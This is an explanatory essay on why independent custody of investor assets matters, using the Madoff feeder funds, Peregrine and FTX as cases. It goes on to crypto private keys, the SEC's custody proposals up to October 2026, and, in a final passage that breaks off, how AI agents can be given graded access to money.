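Asking a custodian what it holds works only if the custodian has the assets and its answer reaches the person who asked. Madoff's European investors had large banks as custodians, but the banks left the assets with BLMIS. Peregrine Financial Group, an American futures broker, kept its customers' money at a bank, but its owner forged the bank's replies. The crypto exchange FTX held its customers' assets itself, and its founder also controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research, that could take them.

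| | Luxalpha and Thema (European funds) | Peregrine | FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could move the assets | BLMIS, once it had the funds' cash | The owner, by phone or fax to the bank | Alameda, and the founder who controlled both firms |
| Who produced the evidence | BLMIS | The owner, with forged bank documents | FTX |
| Missing check | Delivery of the securities to someone other than BLMIS | A bank reply that the owner could not intercept or replace | An outside comparison of customers' balances with the assets held |
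| Amount lost | Nearly all of Luxalpha's stated $1.4 billion, and about $312 million of Thema's cash | More than $215 million | About $8 billion |

### Banks that handed the assets back to Madoff

Many retail funds in the European Union take a standard legal form called UCITS. Each must entrust its assets to a custodian, which European law calls a depositary. Before Madoff's arrest, no company could both manage a UCITS fund and act as its depositary, so Europe already had a version of the separation that the SEC declined to require in 2009. But the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) acknowledged that the law did not cover a depositary that passed the assets to the manager's own firm.

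Luxalpha was a Luxembourg fund that invested with Madoff. UBS companies were both its custodian and its administrator, according to Private Banker International. In a lawsuit against UBS, the Madoff Trustee alleges that the bank delegated these roles to Madoff's firm, BLMIS, because Madoff demanded it, and protected itself with indemnity agreements and insurance. In November 2008 Luxalpha reported net assets of $1.4 billion. After the fraud collapsed, lawyers said the fund had about €38.8 million left, according to Bloomberg's *UBS must transfer Madoff-linked funds to liquidator*.

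UBS responded that investors had asked for a fund that would invest with Madoff, knew that his firm held the assets, and had signed a waiver, according to The Financial Express' *Madoff case to test Luxembourg fund rules*. That may be a fair answer to those investors, but if a custodian can sign away responsibility for holding the assets, an investor learns very little from seeing its name on a fund's documents.

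Thema, an Irish fund, appointed HSBC as its custodian, and HSBC appointed Madoff's firm, BLMIS, as sub-custodian to hold the assets on its behalf, according to the law firm Maples and Calder (2016). HSBC estimated that Thema was worth $1.1 billion on paper in November 2008, but that the fund had sent Madoff only about $312 million more than it had withdrawn, according to WealthBriefing. Most of the difference was profit that Madoff's staff had invented.

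Court records show how this worked for Herald, a Cayman Islands fund whose custodian was HSBC's Luxembourg unit. A bank that HSBC later bought signed a sub-custody agreement with BLMIS in 2002 and added Herald to it in 2004. The bank opened an account for Herald at BLMIS and sent the fund's cash there. BLMIS sent statements back to Luxembourg. According to the Luxembourg Court of Cassation (2025), the country's highest court for such cases, the bank then entered the securities in its own books based on what BLMIS had told it.

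Herald's auditor sensibly asked the bank what securities it held. The bank referred the auditor to an attached statement from BLMIS. The reply came from an international bank, but the evidence still came from the computer on which Madoff's staff entered their invented trades.

Some of the bank's employees saw the problem and wrote about it in emails, which Herald's lawyers later quoted to the Luxembourg Court of Appeal (2024). In October 2002 one employee wrote of Madoff, "He is the manager, the broker and custodian to his accounts," and called this a red flag. In May 2005 a chief risk manager at HSBC wrote in a paper that the bank lacked real independent evidence of the trading, and that appointing a sub-custodian it could not properly supervise might cost it a lot of money. The paper recommended that a major accounting firm independently review BLMIS's controls, much like the internal control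 report that the SEC later required.

The first court to hear the case concluded that the bank must have noticed that it never received the securities supposedly bought for Herald. The bank could have run a simpler test by asking BLMIS to deliver some of them to an account at another firm. Madoff would then have had to buy real shares, refuse or make excuses, and excuses for not delivering shares in the largest American companies would have been hard to believe.

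The bank, by its own figures, sent BLMIS about $2.06 billion of Herald's money between 2004 and 2008 and got back $568 million, leaving $1.49 billion missing.

### Sixteen years of litigation

Investors could not easily recover their losses from the banks. In 2011 HSBC agreed to pay $62.5 million to settle an American class action over Thema, but a federal judge, Richard Berman, rejected the deal as unfair to investors (Stempel, *U.S. judge rejects an HSBC settlement in Madoff case*, 2011). That November Berman dismissed most of the claims over Thema, Herald and another fund because Ireland and Luxembourg were more suitable places to hear them (Cleary Gottlieb, *HSBC Entities and BNY Mellon Win Dismissal of Madoff Feeder Fund Investor*, 2011).

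Thema's own case against HSBC reached trial in Dublin in 2013. The court had set aside 14 weeks, but the two sides settled on the 17th day, according to The Irish Times' *Madoff ponzi investors settle action in Commercial Court*. The judge therefore did not rule on what a custodian owes a fund when its sub-custodian turns out to be a fraud.

A Luxembourg court told a group of Luxalpha investors that they could not claim against UBS individually and had to go through the fund's liquidators, according to Swissinfo's *UBS cleared in Madoff case*. Luxalpha and a similar fund that UBS served as custodian had together lost about $1.7 billion. The second fund's liquidators did not settle with Picard until June 2025 (SIPC, 2025).

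Herald sued HSBC in April 2009. The district court rejected its claim for the securities in 2013, holding that a custodian had to return only the assets in its own keeping, not those it had left with someone else. This reading would have made delegation a complete defence. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in December 2024. It found that BLMIS was the bank's sub-custodian rather than a second custodian chosen by Herald, and that the contract made the bank responsible for a sub-custodian's acts as if they were its own. Since nobody could hand over the securities, the bank owed their value in cash.

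In October 2025 Luxembourg's Court of Cassation rejected HSBC's appeal over the securities but accepted its appeal over a separate claim for $522 million in cash. HSBC's *Update on Herald Fund SPC litigation relating to the Madoff fraud* (2025) announced the result. Insurance Journal's *HSBC to Take $1.1 Billion Hit After Luxembourg Court Ruling in Madoff* (2025) reported that the bank set aside $1.1 billion and planned a further appeal.

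The Luxembourg courts held the bank responsible for the securities listed on Madoff's statements, even though those securities had never existed. The New York courts ignored them and counted only cash paid in and taken out. The Luxembourg approach seems fair, because the bank had recorded the securities in its own books and told an auditor that it held them. The final sum will be lower than the value on the statements because the Court of Appeal told Herald to deduct what it had already received from the liquidation of BLMIS.

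### The European answer

EU countries had different rules on whether a fund's custodian had to replace shares stolen by a sub-custodian. In some, the custodian owed nothing if it could show that it had chosen and monitored the sub-custodian carefully (a negligence standard). In others, it had to replace the shares however careful it had been (strict liability). The European Commission wanted strict liability throughout the EU.

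The EU first changed the rules for hedge funds and other funds outside the UCITS system, in its 2011 directive on alternative investment fund managers (AIFMD). The 2014 UCITS V directive brought similar rules to retail funds. Societe Generale (2018), itself a custodian, describes the UCITS V provisions on custodians as a nearly word-for-word copy of AIFMD's.

Under UCITS V, only a central bank, an ordinary bank or another authorised firm with enough capital can be a fund's custodian, according to a European Parliament summary. The Commission's proposal required the custodian to monitor the fund's cash, and nobody could open a cash account for the fund's transactions without the custodian's knowledge. The proposal also required the custodian to choose its sub-custodians carefully and keep monitoring them.

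If securities in custody are lost, the custodian must promptly return identical ones or pay their value. Its only defence is that the loss came from an external event beyond its reasonable control. Delegating custody does not reduce this duty. AIFMD had let a custodian transfer the duty to a third party, but UCITS V ended that option, according to Global Custody's *Keeping up the gold standard*.

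The custodian can also be liable for supervising the fund badly. The directive (European Union, 2014) gives the example of a custodian that fails to act when a fund makes investments that the fund's rules forbid.

The European Banking Federation, the banks' trade association, objected that a custodian sometimes has little choice of sub-custodian in a foreign country. If the local firm failed and local law did not recognise the fund's assets as separate, the custodian would still have to replace them (EBF 2012). This objection is reasonable for a small market with one or two custodians, but it does not apply to the banks that used BLMIS, because New York had many other custodians.

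The proposal left it to later rules to define when a security counts as lost. Shares that a sub-custodian steals are clearly lost, but Madoff's had never existed. If custodians could escape liability by proving that a security never existed, they would be better off when a fraud was complete than when it was partial.

The American rule puts its duties on the adviser and has an outside accountant look for missing assets, while the European directives put the duties on the custodian and make it pay if the assets are gone. Strict liability has the advantage of influencing the custodian's decisions before anyone suspects a fraud. HSBC's risk manager warned in 2005 that BLMIS might prove expensive. If the law had clearly made the bank liable for the entire balance, her colleagues would have had a much stronger reason to insist on the review or move the assets.

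But liability protects investors only to the extent that the custodian can pay. It would have protected investors in Luxalpha and Thema, who could sue UBS and HSBC, but not Madoff's direct clients, whose custodian was BLMIS.

### How Peregrine's owner forged his bank's replies

Peregrine had to keep its customers' money apart from its own, and it put some of that money in an account at U.S. Bank in Cedar Falls, Iowa. The bank was an independent custodian, and nobody at Peregrine could change the bank's records. But Russell Wasendorf Sr., Peregrine's owner and chief executive, controlled what everyone else learned about those records.

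Wasendorf told U.S. Bank to discuss the account with nobody at Peregrine except himself and his assistant. The bank's computer had a note that he had authorised no confirmations of the balance. These details come from the *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, filed against the bank.

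Wasendorf made false bank statements with Photoshop and an inkjet printer. The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry body that examined Peregrine, tried to confirm the balance directly with the bank, but the address it wrote to was a post office box that Wasendorf had rented. He collected the forms, forged a signature, filled in a false balance and posted them back, according to Fox Business' *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds*.

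The NFA used the same procedure as an accountant in a surprise examination, but Wasendorf controlled all the replies. The NFA needed to find the bank's address itself, which it could have done quickly with a phone book.

In May 2011 a form did reach the bank. According to the complaint, a banker filled in the true balance of $7.1 million, returned the form to the NFA and gave Wasendorf a copy. Wasendorf then sent the NFA his own version, which showed $218,650,550. If the complaint is right, the NFA had two replies about the same account, with one balance about 31 times the other, and the fraud still lasted another 14 months.

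Peregrine's auditor missed the fraud too. Wasendorf had sent her forged bank confirmations along with the false statements, according to the CFTC (2013). She ran a one-person firm from a private home, according to Finance Magnates' *US Authorities Ban PFG Auditor Permanently One Year After Firm Failure*. As with BLMIS, a very small firm was auditing a business that claimed to hold hundreds of millions of dollars for customers.

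The bank also had evidence in one of Peregrine's financial statements, dated August 2004, which listed about $90 million at U.S. Bank. The banker who managed the relationship had reviewed the statement, and the real balance never exceeded $54 million. The CFTC also alleged that the bank knowingly let Wasendorf use the account to pay for his private plane, his restaurant and his divorce settlement, and that it treated customers' money as security for loans to him and his companies.

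In 2012 the NFA began pressing Wasendorf to let it confirm balances electronically, directly with the bank. These requests go through a confirmation service, so the firm being examined does not supply the bank's address or handle the reply. Brian Fox (2012) of Confirmation.com, which sells this service, says the electronic reply showed about $6 million at the end of 2011, when Peregrine's statement showed about $220 million.

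Wasendorf attempted suicide on 9 July 2012 and left a note confessing to the fraud. Peregrine had just told the NFA that it held more than $220 million of customers' money, when it actually held about $5.1 million, according to the CFTC (2012). The firm had more than 24,000 customers. Wasendorf had taken more than $215 million over about two decades, and a court sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

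Electronic confirmation is a cheap and effective defence against this kind of forgery, but only if the auditor asks about every account and the bank holds the assets. If HSBC had replied to Herald's auditor through a secure electronic service, the reply would still have contained Madoff's false figures.

### How Alameda reached FTX customers' assets

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the crypto trading firm Alameda in 2017 and the exchange FTX in 2019, and he controlled both. Alameda was FTX's largest customer and main market maker, so FTX gave it a line of credit and let its account go below zero. Exchanges have ordinary reasons to give a market maker credit, since it has to keep offering to buy and sell. But FTX was lending to its founder's other company while holding its other customers' assets.

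A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in June 2026. Judge Parker's opinion in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026) describes trial evidence that Alameda reached customers' money in two ways.

Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that he and Sam Bankman-Fried had written "special privileges" into FTX's code that let Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, withdraw unlimited amounts. Alameda had a credit line of $65 billion, more than four times what all of FTX's customers traded on a busy day.

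Alameda also received customers' money directly. Wang testified that some of the money customers thought they were depositing with FTX went into Alameda's bank account. Alameda could spend that money without withdrawing anything from the exchange.

Unlike Madoff, FTX did not need to invent trades for its customers. Suppose an exchange owes its customers $100 and holds $100. A sister company then borrows $60 from the exchange. The exchange's books still balance, because the remaining $40 and the $60 loan add up to the $100 it owes customers. Each customer sees the right balance on the screen and can withdraw a small sum at once. But if customers together ask for more than $40, the exchange can pay them only if the sister company repays the loan.

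FTX's sister company, Alameda, could not repay. Its net assets fell from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June 2022, and its lenders recalled some of their loans. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda by then, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' money and to send one of them a false balance sheet. Other customer money went to property, political donations and investments.

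On 2 November 2022 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and FTX customers rushed to withdraw their funds. The exchange filed for bankruptcy nine days later. Bankman-Fried had taken about $8 billion from customers, according to Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026). The trial court sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion.

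Customers' evidence that their assets were safe came from FTX's own screens and from Bankman-Fried, who wrote on Twitter that FTX did not invest client assets. An outsider could have exposed the shortage by comparing customers' total balances with the assets FTX held, leaving out what Alameda owed. An independent custodian might have prevented the shortage, because a firm that Bankman-Fried did not control would have had to approve Alameda's withdrawals.

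Bankman-Fried's main defence was that customers would eventually have got their money back. He testified that when he learned of Alameda's $8 billion debt to FTX, he believed that Alameda's assets exceeded its debts, including that one, by $10 billion. Some of FTX's investments later did very well. Its stake in the AI company Anthropic in particular helped to repay customers, according to Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the crypto industry.

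The appeals court answered that deceiving people to take their money is fraud even if the taker means to return it and does. Bankman-Fried's own testimony also shows why customers should not have had to depend on his investments. He said that soon after he posted that FTX's assets were "fine", a market crash cut Alameda's $10 billion surplus to little more than zero. FTX's customers had agreed to bear the risk of the coins they bought, but not Alameda's losses, and they would have received none of its profits.

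*Crypto custody*, by Zetzsche, Sinnig and Nikolakopoulou, found that crypto firms had combined custody with trading and lending, mixed clients' assets with their own, and used clients' assets to cover trading losses. This was common practice, and FTX was the largest example. In 2024 many custodians' terms still allowed them to reuse clients' assets. The EU's 2023 crypto law, MiCA, restricts this. Zetzsche and his co-authors think the law does well at making custodians organise themselves properly, but gives clients too little protection if the custodian or another firm it relies on gets into trouble.

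### What independent custody cannot stop

Even a careful custodian cannot protect investors when an asset's price collapses. In May 2022 the linked crypto assets Terra and Luna lost $50 billion of value in three days, according to Zetzsche and colleagues.

Custody also does little about false valuations. A listed share has a public market price, but a stake in a private company may not have traded for years, and the manager often decides what it is worth. Suppose a fund has $10 million in cash and private shares that are really worth $10 million. The manager values the shares at $30 million, so the fund appears to be worth $40 million. An investor who owns a quarter of the fund leaves and receives $10 million, which is all the cash. The other investors should have had $15 million, but they are left with shares worth $10 million.

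In this example, the custodian's records and the payment are correct. The manager may also collect a larger fee, since many fees are a percentage of the stated value. To catch the lie, someone has to value the shares independently, as a fund's auditor is supposed to do.

Alameda held large amounts of cryptocurrencies connected to FTX, and their value fell as customers left the exchange. Even an honest count of the coins would not have revealed the danger, because they were worth much less when FTX was in trouble, which was when Alameda needed to sell them.

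Some assets cannot be placed in custody in the ordinary way. European custodians only verify that the fund owns these assets and keep a record of them. They rely on documents from the fund or its manager and on outside evidence "where available", according to Clifford Chance's *Legal regime of the depositaries under UCITS V* (2014). If a dishonest manager forges a contract for a private investment and no outside evidence exists, the custodian may record an asset that doesn't exist, and this risk is greatest for the investments that are also the hardest to value.

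Separate firms can collude, and a dishonest adviser can often choose the custodian. If one custodian in 100 would help with a theft, an adviser who approaches one at random has a 1% chance of finding an accomplice. Approaching 50 raises the chance to 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39), but any of the honest custodians might report the adviser.

A custodian that takes no part in a fraud may also fail to act because it wants to keep the client. The Madoff Trustee's complaint quotes a UBS instruction to accept Luxalpha because the bank could not allow itself to "lose $300 million". According to the CFTC, U.S. Bank thought it important to keep Wasendorf's goodwill. Neither bank shared an owner with its client, so each would have met the usual definition of an independent custodian.

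## Private keys and the SEC's 2026 proposal to let advisers hold crypto

A bank can hold listed shares while an adviser trades them. Separating custody from trading is harder with crypto assets such as bitcoin. A bitcoin is an entry on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Transferring it requires a secret number called a private key, and anyone who has the key can make the transfer.

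### Why a key combines trading with possession

Crypto assets sit at addresses, which work a little like account numbers. To send coins, someone uses the address's private key to sign a message such as "move 10 coins from this address to that one". The network's computers can check the signature without seeing the key. If the signature is valid and the address holds enough coins, the computers record the transfer, regardless of who signed it or why.

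An adviser who holds the key to a client's address can sell the client's coins by sending them to a buyer, and can steal them through the same steps by sending them to a different address. A custodian of shares normally releases them only as payment arrives, but a blockchain has no such safeguard unless someone adds one. Mistakes are also hard to undo, because Bitcoin has no central operator who can reverse a transfer. If the only copy of a key is lost, nobody can ever move the coins.

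Keys are also easy to copy. An employee could photograph one, leave the firm and empty the address two years later. Until then, no coins would be missing. An accountant who checked the balance and watched the adviser sign a transfer would learn that the adviser had the key, but not whether anyone else did. A careful firm therefore moves its coins to an address with a new key when someone who had access to the old one leaves.

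The simplest way to separate the two powers again is for a custodian to hold the key and take trading instructions from the adviser. The custodian then has to check where the coins are going before it signs, because if it signs whatever the adviser asks for, the adviser has as much control over the coins as if it held the key.

### Dividing control of an address

Many blockchains allow addresses that require signatures from several keys, such as any two of three. The holder of a single key can also split it into shares, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

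Suppose the key is 42 and a randomly chosen number is 13. The line *y* = 42 + 13*x* has the value 55 at *x* = 1, 68 at *x* = 2 and 81 at *x* = 3. Three people each get one of these points as their share, and any two of them can work out the line. From 55 and 81, the slope is (81 − 55) / 2 = 13, so the key is 55 − 13 = 42. Someone who has only the 55 can't work out the key, because lines through that point can cross *x* = 0 at any value. Real keys are far longer, and the arithmetic is adapted so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

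If the holders combine their shares to sign, whoever combines them briefly has the whole key and could keep it. In newer systems, each holder's computer produces part of the signature, so the complete key never exists in one place.

Splitting a key makes theft harder but can make loss more likely. Suppose that each year, each holder has a 1% chance of losing a key or share and a 1% chance of a thief getting it, and that these events are independent.

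| Arrangement | Chance that nobody can move the assets | Chance that a thief can move them |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 1% |
| Two holders, both needed | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three holders, any two needed | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The last arrangement looks excellent only if we assume the three key holders are independent. If they all work for the same firm, its owner can tell two of them to sign. Madoff's employees helped him for years, and FTX's chief technology officer helped write the code that let Alameda take customers' money. Splitting a key within a firm protects clients from one dishonest employee, but protecting them from the firm's owner requires a holder outside the firm.

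### What a public ledger can prove

The National Law Review explains that a blockchain shows each wallet's activity and balance but has no central record of who owns the assets. This is still much better evidence than Madoff's clients had, because a client or accountant who knows a crypto address can look up its balance without asking the firm that controls it. Madoff, by contrast, could print imitation DTC reports, and Peregrine's owner could forge his bank's replies.

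Like DTC's records, the ledger shows what is held but not what the firm owes its clients. If an address holds 100 coins, an adviser can tell four clients that they each own 40, and each client who looks up the address will see more than enough coins to cover their own 40.

Separate addresses make holdings much easier to check, because a client who is owed 40 coins should find exactly 40. A dishonest adviser could still give the same address to two clients with equal holdings, but an accountant with the full client list would notice the duplicate. The adviser could also point to a stranger's coins. To rule that out, the client can make up a sentence and ask the adviser to sign it with the address's key, which proves that someone with the key is cooperating.

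### The 2023 proposal

The current custody rule covers only funds and securities. Many crypto advisers argued that the rule did not apply to them because their clients' coins were neither, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. In February 2023 the SEC voted 4 to 1 to propose a replacement, the safeguarding rule (Chapman and Cutler, *SEC Proposes Expansion of Investment Adviser Custody Rule*, 2023). The replacement would have covered every kind of client asset. Carlton Fields' *SEC Proposes to Remake Advisers Act Custody Rule for a Modern World* mentions rare coins, artwork and real estate as well as crypto.

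Under the proposal, a qualified custodian would have had possession or control of a crypto asset if it held enough of the keys that the adviser could not transfer ownership without the custodian. The adviser could have held a share of a key as long as the custodian's share was always necessary. An arrangement that needed any two of three shares would probably have failed this test if the custodian held only one, because the adviser could have combined its own share with the third holder's.

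Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, said the proposal would help stop advisers from misusing or losing investors' assets, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC proposes expanding advisor custody rule*. Hester Peirce cast the only vote against it. She doubted such a broad rule was workable, though she hoped to be able to support a final version.

The proposal would also have counted discretionary authority as custody, reversing the SEC's position since 2003. The Investment Adviser Association called this a major departure, PLANADVISER reported. SIFMA argued that the SEC was exceeding its powers by covering discretionary trading and by dictating terms to custodians it did not regulate. SIFMA also predicted that clients would lose most, because fewer firms would offer custody and fees would rise.

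The industry had the better argument on discretionary trading, because custodians' statements and surprise examinations are poor ways to catch bad trades. The test for crypto keys was sounder because it directly addressed the power to take the assets.

The SEC withdrew its proposed safeguarding rule in June 2025 and said that any further action would need a new proposal, according to The Defiant's *SEC Crypto Custody Rewrite Enters White House Review*.

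### The 2025 staff position on state trust companies

By then Paul Atkins had replaced Gensler. He told a conference in May 2025 that advisers and funds should be able to hold crypto themselves under certain circumstances, according to Axios' *New SEC chair intends to write rules for crypto* (2025). But the SEC's staff first made it easier to use an outside custodian.

A state trust company is a firm that a US state has licensed to hold assets for other people. Some specialise in crypto, but it was unclear whether they counted as banks, and so as qualified custodians. SEC staff addressed this on 30 September 2025 in a no-action letter, a statement that they will not recommend enforcement over a particular practice. Akin Gump's *SEC Allows State-Chartered Trust Companies to Serve as Crypto Custodians* (2025) calls the letter a significant departure from the SEC's earlier position.

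The letter lets advisers and regulated funds keep crypto, and the cash they need to trade it, at a state trust company. They must look into the company before hiring it and again every year, according to the law firm Dechert (2025). Another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, adds that the company must keep customers' crypto apart from its own property, and that an adviser must tell its clients about the material risks and reasonably conclude that the arrangement is in their best interest.

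This approach gave advisers more custodians to choose from while keeping custodians separate from the adviser. But a no-action letter does not change the rule, and later staff could withdraw it. It also did not provide custody for assets that no custodian supported.

In December 2025, lawyers at two crypto investment firms offered the SEC a draft, the *Custody Rule Modernization Model Framework* (2025), for safeguarding crypto without a qualified custodian. One of the lawyers, Jay Stolkin, worked for Multicoin Capital, which advises private funds that invest in crypto companies and networks. Firms like this have an interest in such a rule because they may want to buy new assets before custodians are ready to hold them.

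### The proposal of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the SEC issued release IA-7023, which proposes to allow adviser self-custody of crypto, where an adviser holds all or part of the private keys to its clients' assets. According to *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026), a HedgeCo article, the SEC's main reason is that custodians may take many months to support a new crypto asset. Atkins said that the existing rules largely predate the internet and leave advisers with no clear way to comply. Peirce, who had opposed the 2023 proposal, pointed out that "self-custody" here refers to advisers holding the keys. Crypto investors usually use the word for holding their own keys, and she stressed that the SEC should protect their right to do so.

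Bureaucracy Times' *Self-Custody, Provided It Isn't Yours* (2026), a commentary by a bitcoin holder, describes most of the conditions. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) adds details on cybersecurity, timing and funds. An adviser that wanted to hold clients' crypto would have to:

- determine in writing, at the outset and again every quarter, that no qualified custodian is available
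- document its expertise
- have two people authorise each transaction
- keep each client's assets at addresses it uses for nobody else
- reduce its cybersecurity risks and review its controls at least once a year
- get an internal control report from an outside accountant within six months, and then every year
- send clients quarterly statements that identify their addresses and encourage them to compare the balance with the blockchain.

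If the client is a regulated fund, such as a mutual fund, its board would also have to decide whether the adviser would take reasonable care of the asset. The board would decide this before the adviser took possession and once a year afterwards.

The 2009 rule already lets an adviser hold client assets if it is also a bank or broker-dealer. The new proposal would extend this to advisers that are neither, and so do not have to meet those firms' capital requirements. The SEC acknowledges that clients face a lower risk of misappropriation when a qualified custodian holds their crypto, and that a separate custodian's statements discourage unauthorised trading. The case for self-custody is therefore that some clients could not otherwise own certain assets through an adviser.

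Permission to hold the keys depends on the adviser's own finding that no custodian is available. The adviser also chooses the investments, so if it wanted to hold the keys, it could buy assets that no custodian supports. Having to repeat the finding every quarter limits this somewhat, but if a custodian began supporting an asset the day after a finding, the adviser might keep the keys for almost three more months. SEC examiners could check a finding fairly easily by asking the main custodians which assets they accepted and when.

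Requiring two people to authorise each transaction would stop an employee from stealing alone and would catch some mistakes, such as a wrong address. It would do little to stop an owner whose colleague is willing to help or too frightened to refuse. The internal control report involves an outsider, but the adviser could hold the keys for up to six months before the first report, and emptying an address takes only minutes.

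The separate addresses and quarterly statements are the best part of the proposal. Under the 2009 rule, a client whose adviser is also the custodian has no outside record to compare with the adviser's statement. Under the proposal, the client would have the blockchain, which the adviser cannot alter. A client who checked it would discover missing coins, though usually too late to recover them. The protection depends on clients checking, as it does with the 2009 fee exemption.

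### What clients would own

Each client would have to agree in writing to treat the crypto as a financial asset and the adviser as a securities intermediary under Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted. Clients hold shares through broker-dealers in roughly the same way. The firm controls the asset, and the client has rights against the firm.

The agreement matters if the adviser goes bankrupt. The SEC explains that under Article 8 the assets do not belong to the intermediary, so its creditors generally cannot take them. If an adviser goes bankrupt holding 100 coins for clients and owing its landlord and lenders $5 million, the clients should get the 100 coins. But if the adviser had already stolen 60, Article 8 would not bring those back, and the clients could only share the remaining 40 and sue for the rest.

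Bureaucracy Times objects that a claim against an adviser is different from being the only person able to sign a transfer. That's true, and it applies to crypto held at an independent custodian too. But a client of an independent custodian can also ask a second firm, and can probably sue it.

### Discretionary trading

The SEC has abandoned its 2023 position and now means to keep discretionary trading outside the custody requirements, as Shaw reports.

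An adviser's power over clients' crypto depends on how it trades. An adviser that sends orders to a custodian, which holds the keys and checks each transfer, is in much the same position as one that trades shares through a bank. But an adviser that trades by signing transfers can take the assets. The proposal's definition of self-custody reflects this by covering an adviser that holds even part of the keys.

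Many crypto exchanges require customers to deposit coins before selling them, so the coins leave the custodian before any payment arrives. Until it does, the client depends on the exchange, as FTX's customers did. The definition of custody cannot remove this risk, because an adviser can stay within its trading authority, never touch a key and still leave a client's assets with a firm that loses them. A custodian that exchanges coins for cash at the same moment avoids the risk, but such a custodian is not available for every asset or market.

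### The client's key share

The SEC considered an alternative in which each client would hold a share of the key. The client could not move the assets with this share alone, but nobody else could move them without it, so the adviser would need the client's approval for every transfer. The SEC agreed that this would reduce the risk of unauthorised transfers by the adviser. It still decided against the idea, for the reasons that Bureaucracy Times summarises:

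- A client who lost the share could lose the assets permanently.
- Clients might not protect their shares as well as the SEC can require advisers to.
- Waiting for approval could slow down an adviser that trades often, causing it to miss opportunities.

Bureaucracy Times accepts that the first two are about safety, but argues that the third protects the adviser's strategy rather than the client's coins. This is a little unfair, because a missed trade also costs the client money. When Terra and Luna collapsed in 2022, a client who was asleep or on a plane could not have approved a sale in time.

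A client could reduce the serious risk of loss by keeping a backup of the share in a bank's safe deposit box or splitting the share again between two relatives. The SEC could also have made the arrangement optional, since a retired teacher might reasonably not want the responsibility, while a family office with its own security staff might insist on it. The delay would hardly matter to clients who rarely trade.

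The alternative, splitting the key between adviser and client, would work badly for private funds. The client is the fund itself, which the adviser often controls as general partner. If the adviser held the fund's share as well as its own, the split would protect nobody. An outsider, such as an independent administrator, would need to hold the fund's share.

The proposed rule forbids advisers from sharing key materials with anyone outside the firm, including the client. This keeps careless outsiders away from the keys and makes it clear who is responsible if something goes wrong. But it also appears to prevent an adviser and client from dividing control even when both want to. The SEC would do better to allow such arrangements and require backups.

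### What the proposal would cost

The SEC estimates that the proposal would cost about $4.06 billion over ten years at a discount rate of 3% a year, or $3.45 billion at 7%. These totals are present values, which give less weight to later costs. Either total is equivalent to a constant cost of slightly less than $500 million a year, about four times the annual cost the SEC estimated for its 2009 changes.

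The benefits that the SEC could express in money total $1.5 million over the ten years, or $1.3 million at the higher rate. The comparison with costs leaves out what the SEC says is the main benefit, access to crypto for people who want to invest through advisers and funds, because the SEC could not put a number on it. The figures alone give no reason to think that the benefits exceed the costs, so readers have to judge how much that access is worth.

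Adviser self-custody is the largest single cost, at about $434,000 a year for each adviser. The internal control report could account for much of this, since the SEC estimated in 2025 that an average report under the existing rule cost $366,000. An adviser that charged clients 1% a year would need to hold about $43 million of their crypto in self-custody for the fees to cover that cost. For an adviser holding $5 million, the cost would be nearly 9% of the assets every year.

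The cost would keep most small advisers from holding private keys, whatever the SEC intended. That may protect some clients, because small firms would find it hardest to assign two qualified people to every transaction. But many clients would not get the access that is supposed to justify the rule.

### Reactions and the next step

According to Bureaucracy Times, Peirce noted that the release attributes the shortage of traditional crypto custodians partly to the SEC's own earlier actions and staff statements. If that's right, the shortage may ease as custodians respond to friendlier rules, and fewer advisers should be able to claim no custodian is available. This is also a reason to help more independent custodians enter the market before letting advisers replace them.

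A Bureaucracy Times commentary by a bitcoin holder praises the SEC for encouraging clients to check the blockchain, but criticises it for using the word "self-custody" when the client has no key. People who share this view can already buy bitcoin and hold it themselves, so the proposal matters more to those who want somebody else to manage their investments.

States and watchdog groups have called another SEC crypto plan dangerous and told the agency to withdraw it, according to Law360's *SEC Crypto Offering Plan Draws State Outcry, Industry Ideas*. The plan would exempt some crypto offerings from registration, so it concerns how companies sell crypto assets rather than who holds them. In the 2009 custody debate, the association of state securities regulators backed a ban on advisers holding client assets.

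The custody proposal appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 6 October 2026. PolicyRisk's *Investment Advisers Get Rule Extension for Secure Client Funds* lists it as document 2026-20466, with comments due by 7 December. The comment period was still open on 5 December. The SEC would have to vote again to adopt a final rule, which could differ from the proposal as much as the 2009 rule differed from its own.

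## How AI agents are given access to money

An adviser can hold the private keys to a client's crypto, or it can leave the keys with a custodian and send instructions. People who let AI agents handle their money face a similar choice, with more options in between. An agent that holds the key can send the money anywhere, while an agent with the least access can only draft a transaction for a person to sign.

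Someone who wants an agent to invest $200 of their savings every Friday can arrange this in four common ways. One relies on a signing policy, which is a set of rules, enforced outside the agent, that determine which transactions a service will sign.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who holds the assets | Who records the purchase | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has the private key | The agent | Whoever runs the agent's computer | The blockchain | Nobody beforehand, though the owner can look up the address later |
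| A service signs within a signing policy | The agent, within the policy | The service that has the key | The blockchain and the service | The service, but only against the policy |
| The agent can trade but not withdraw | The agent | The broker or exchange | The broker or exchange | The owner, from the broker's notifications and statements |
| The agent drafts and a person signs | The person, on the agent's proposal | The person | The blockchain | The person, before signing |

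### The agent has the key

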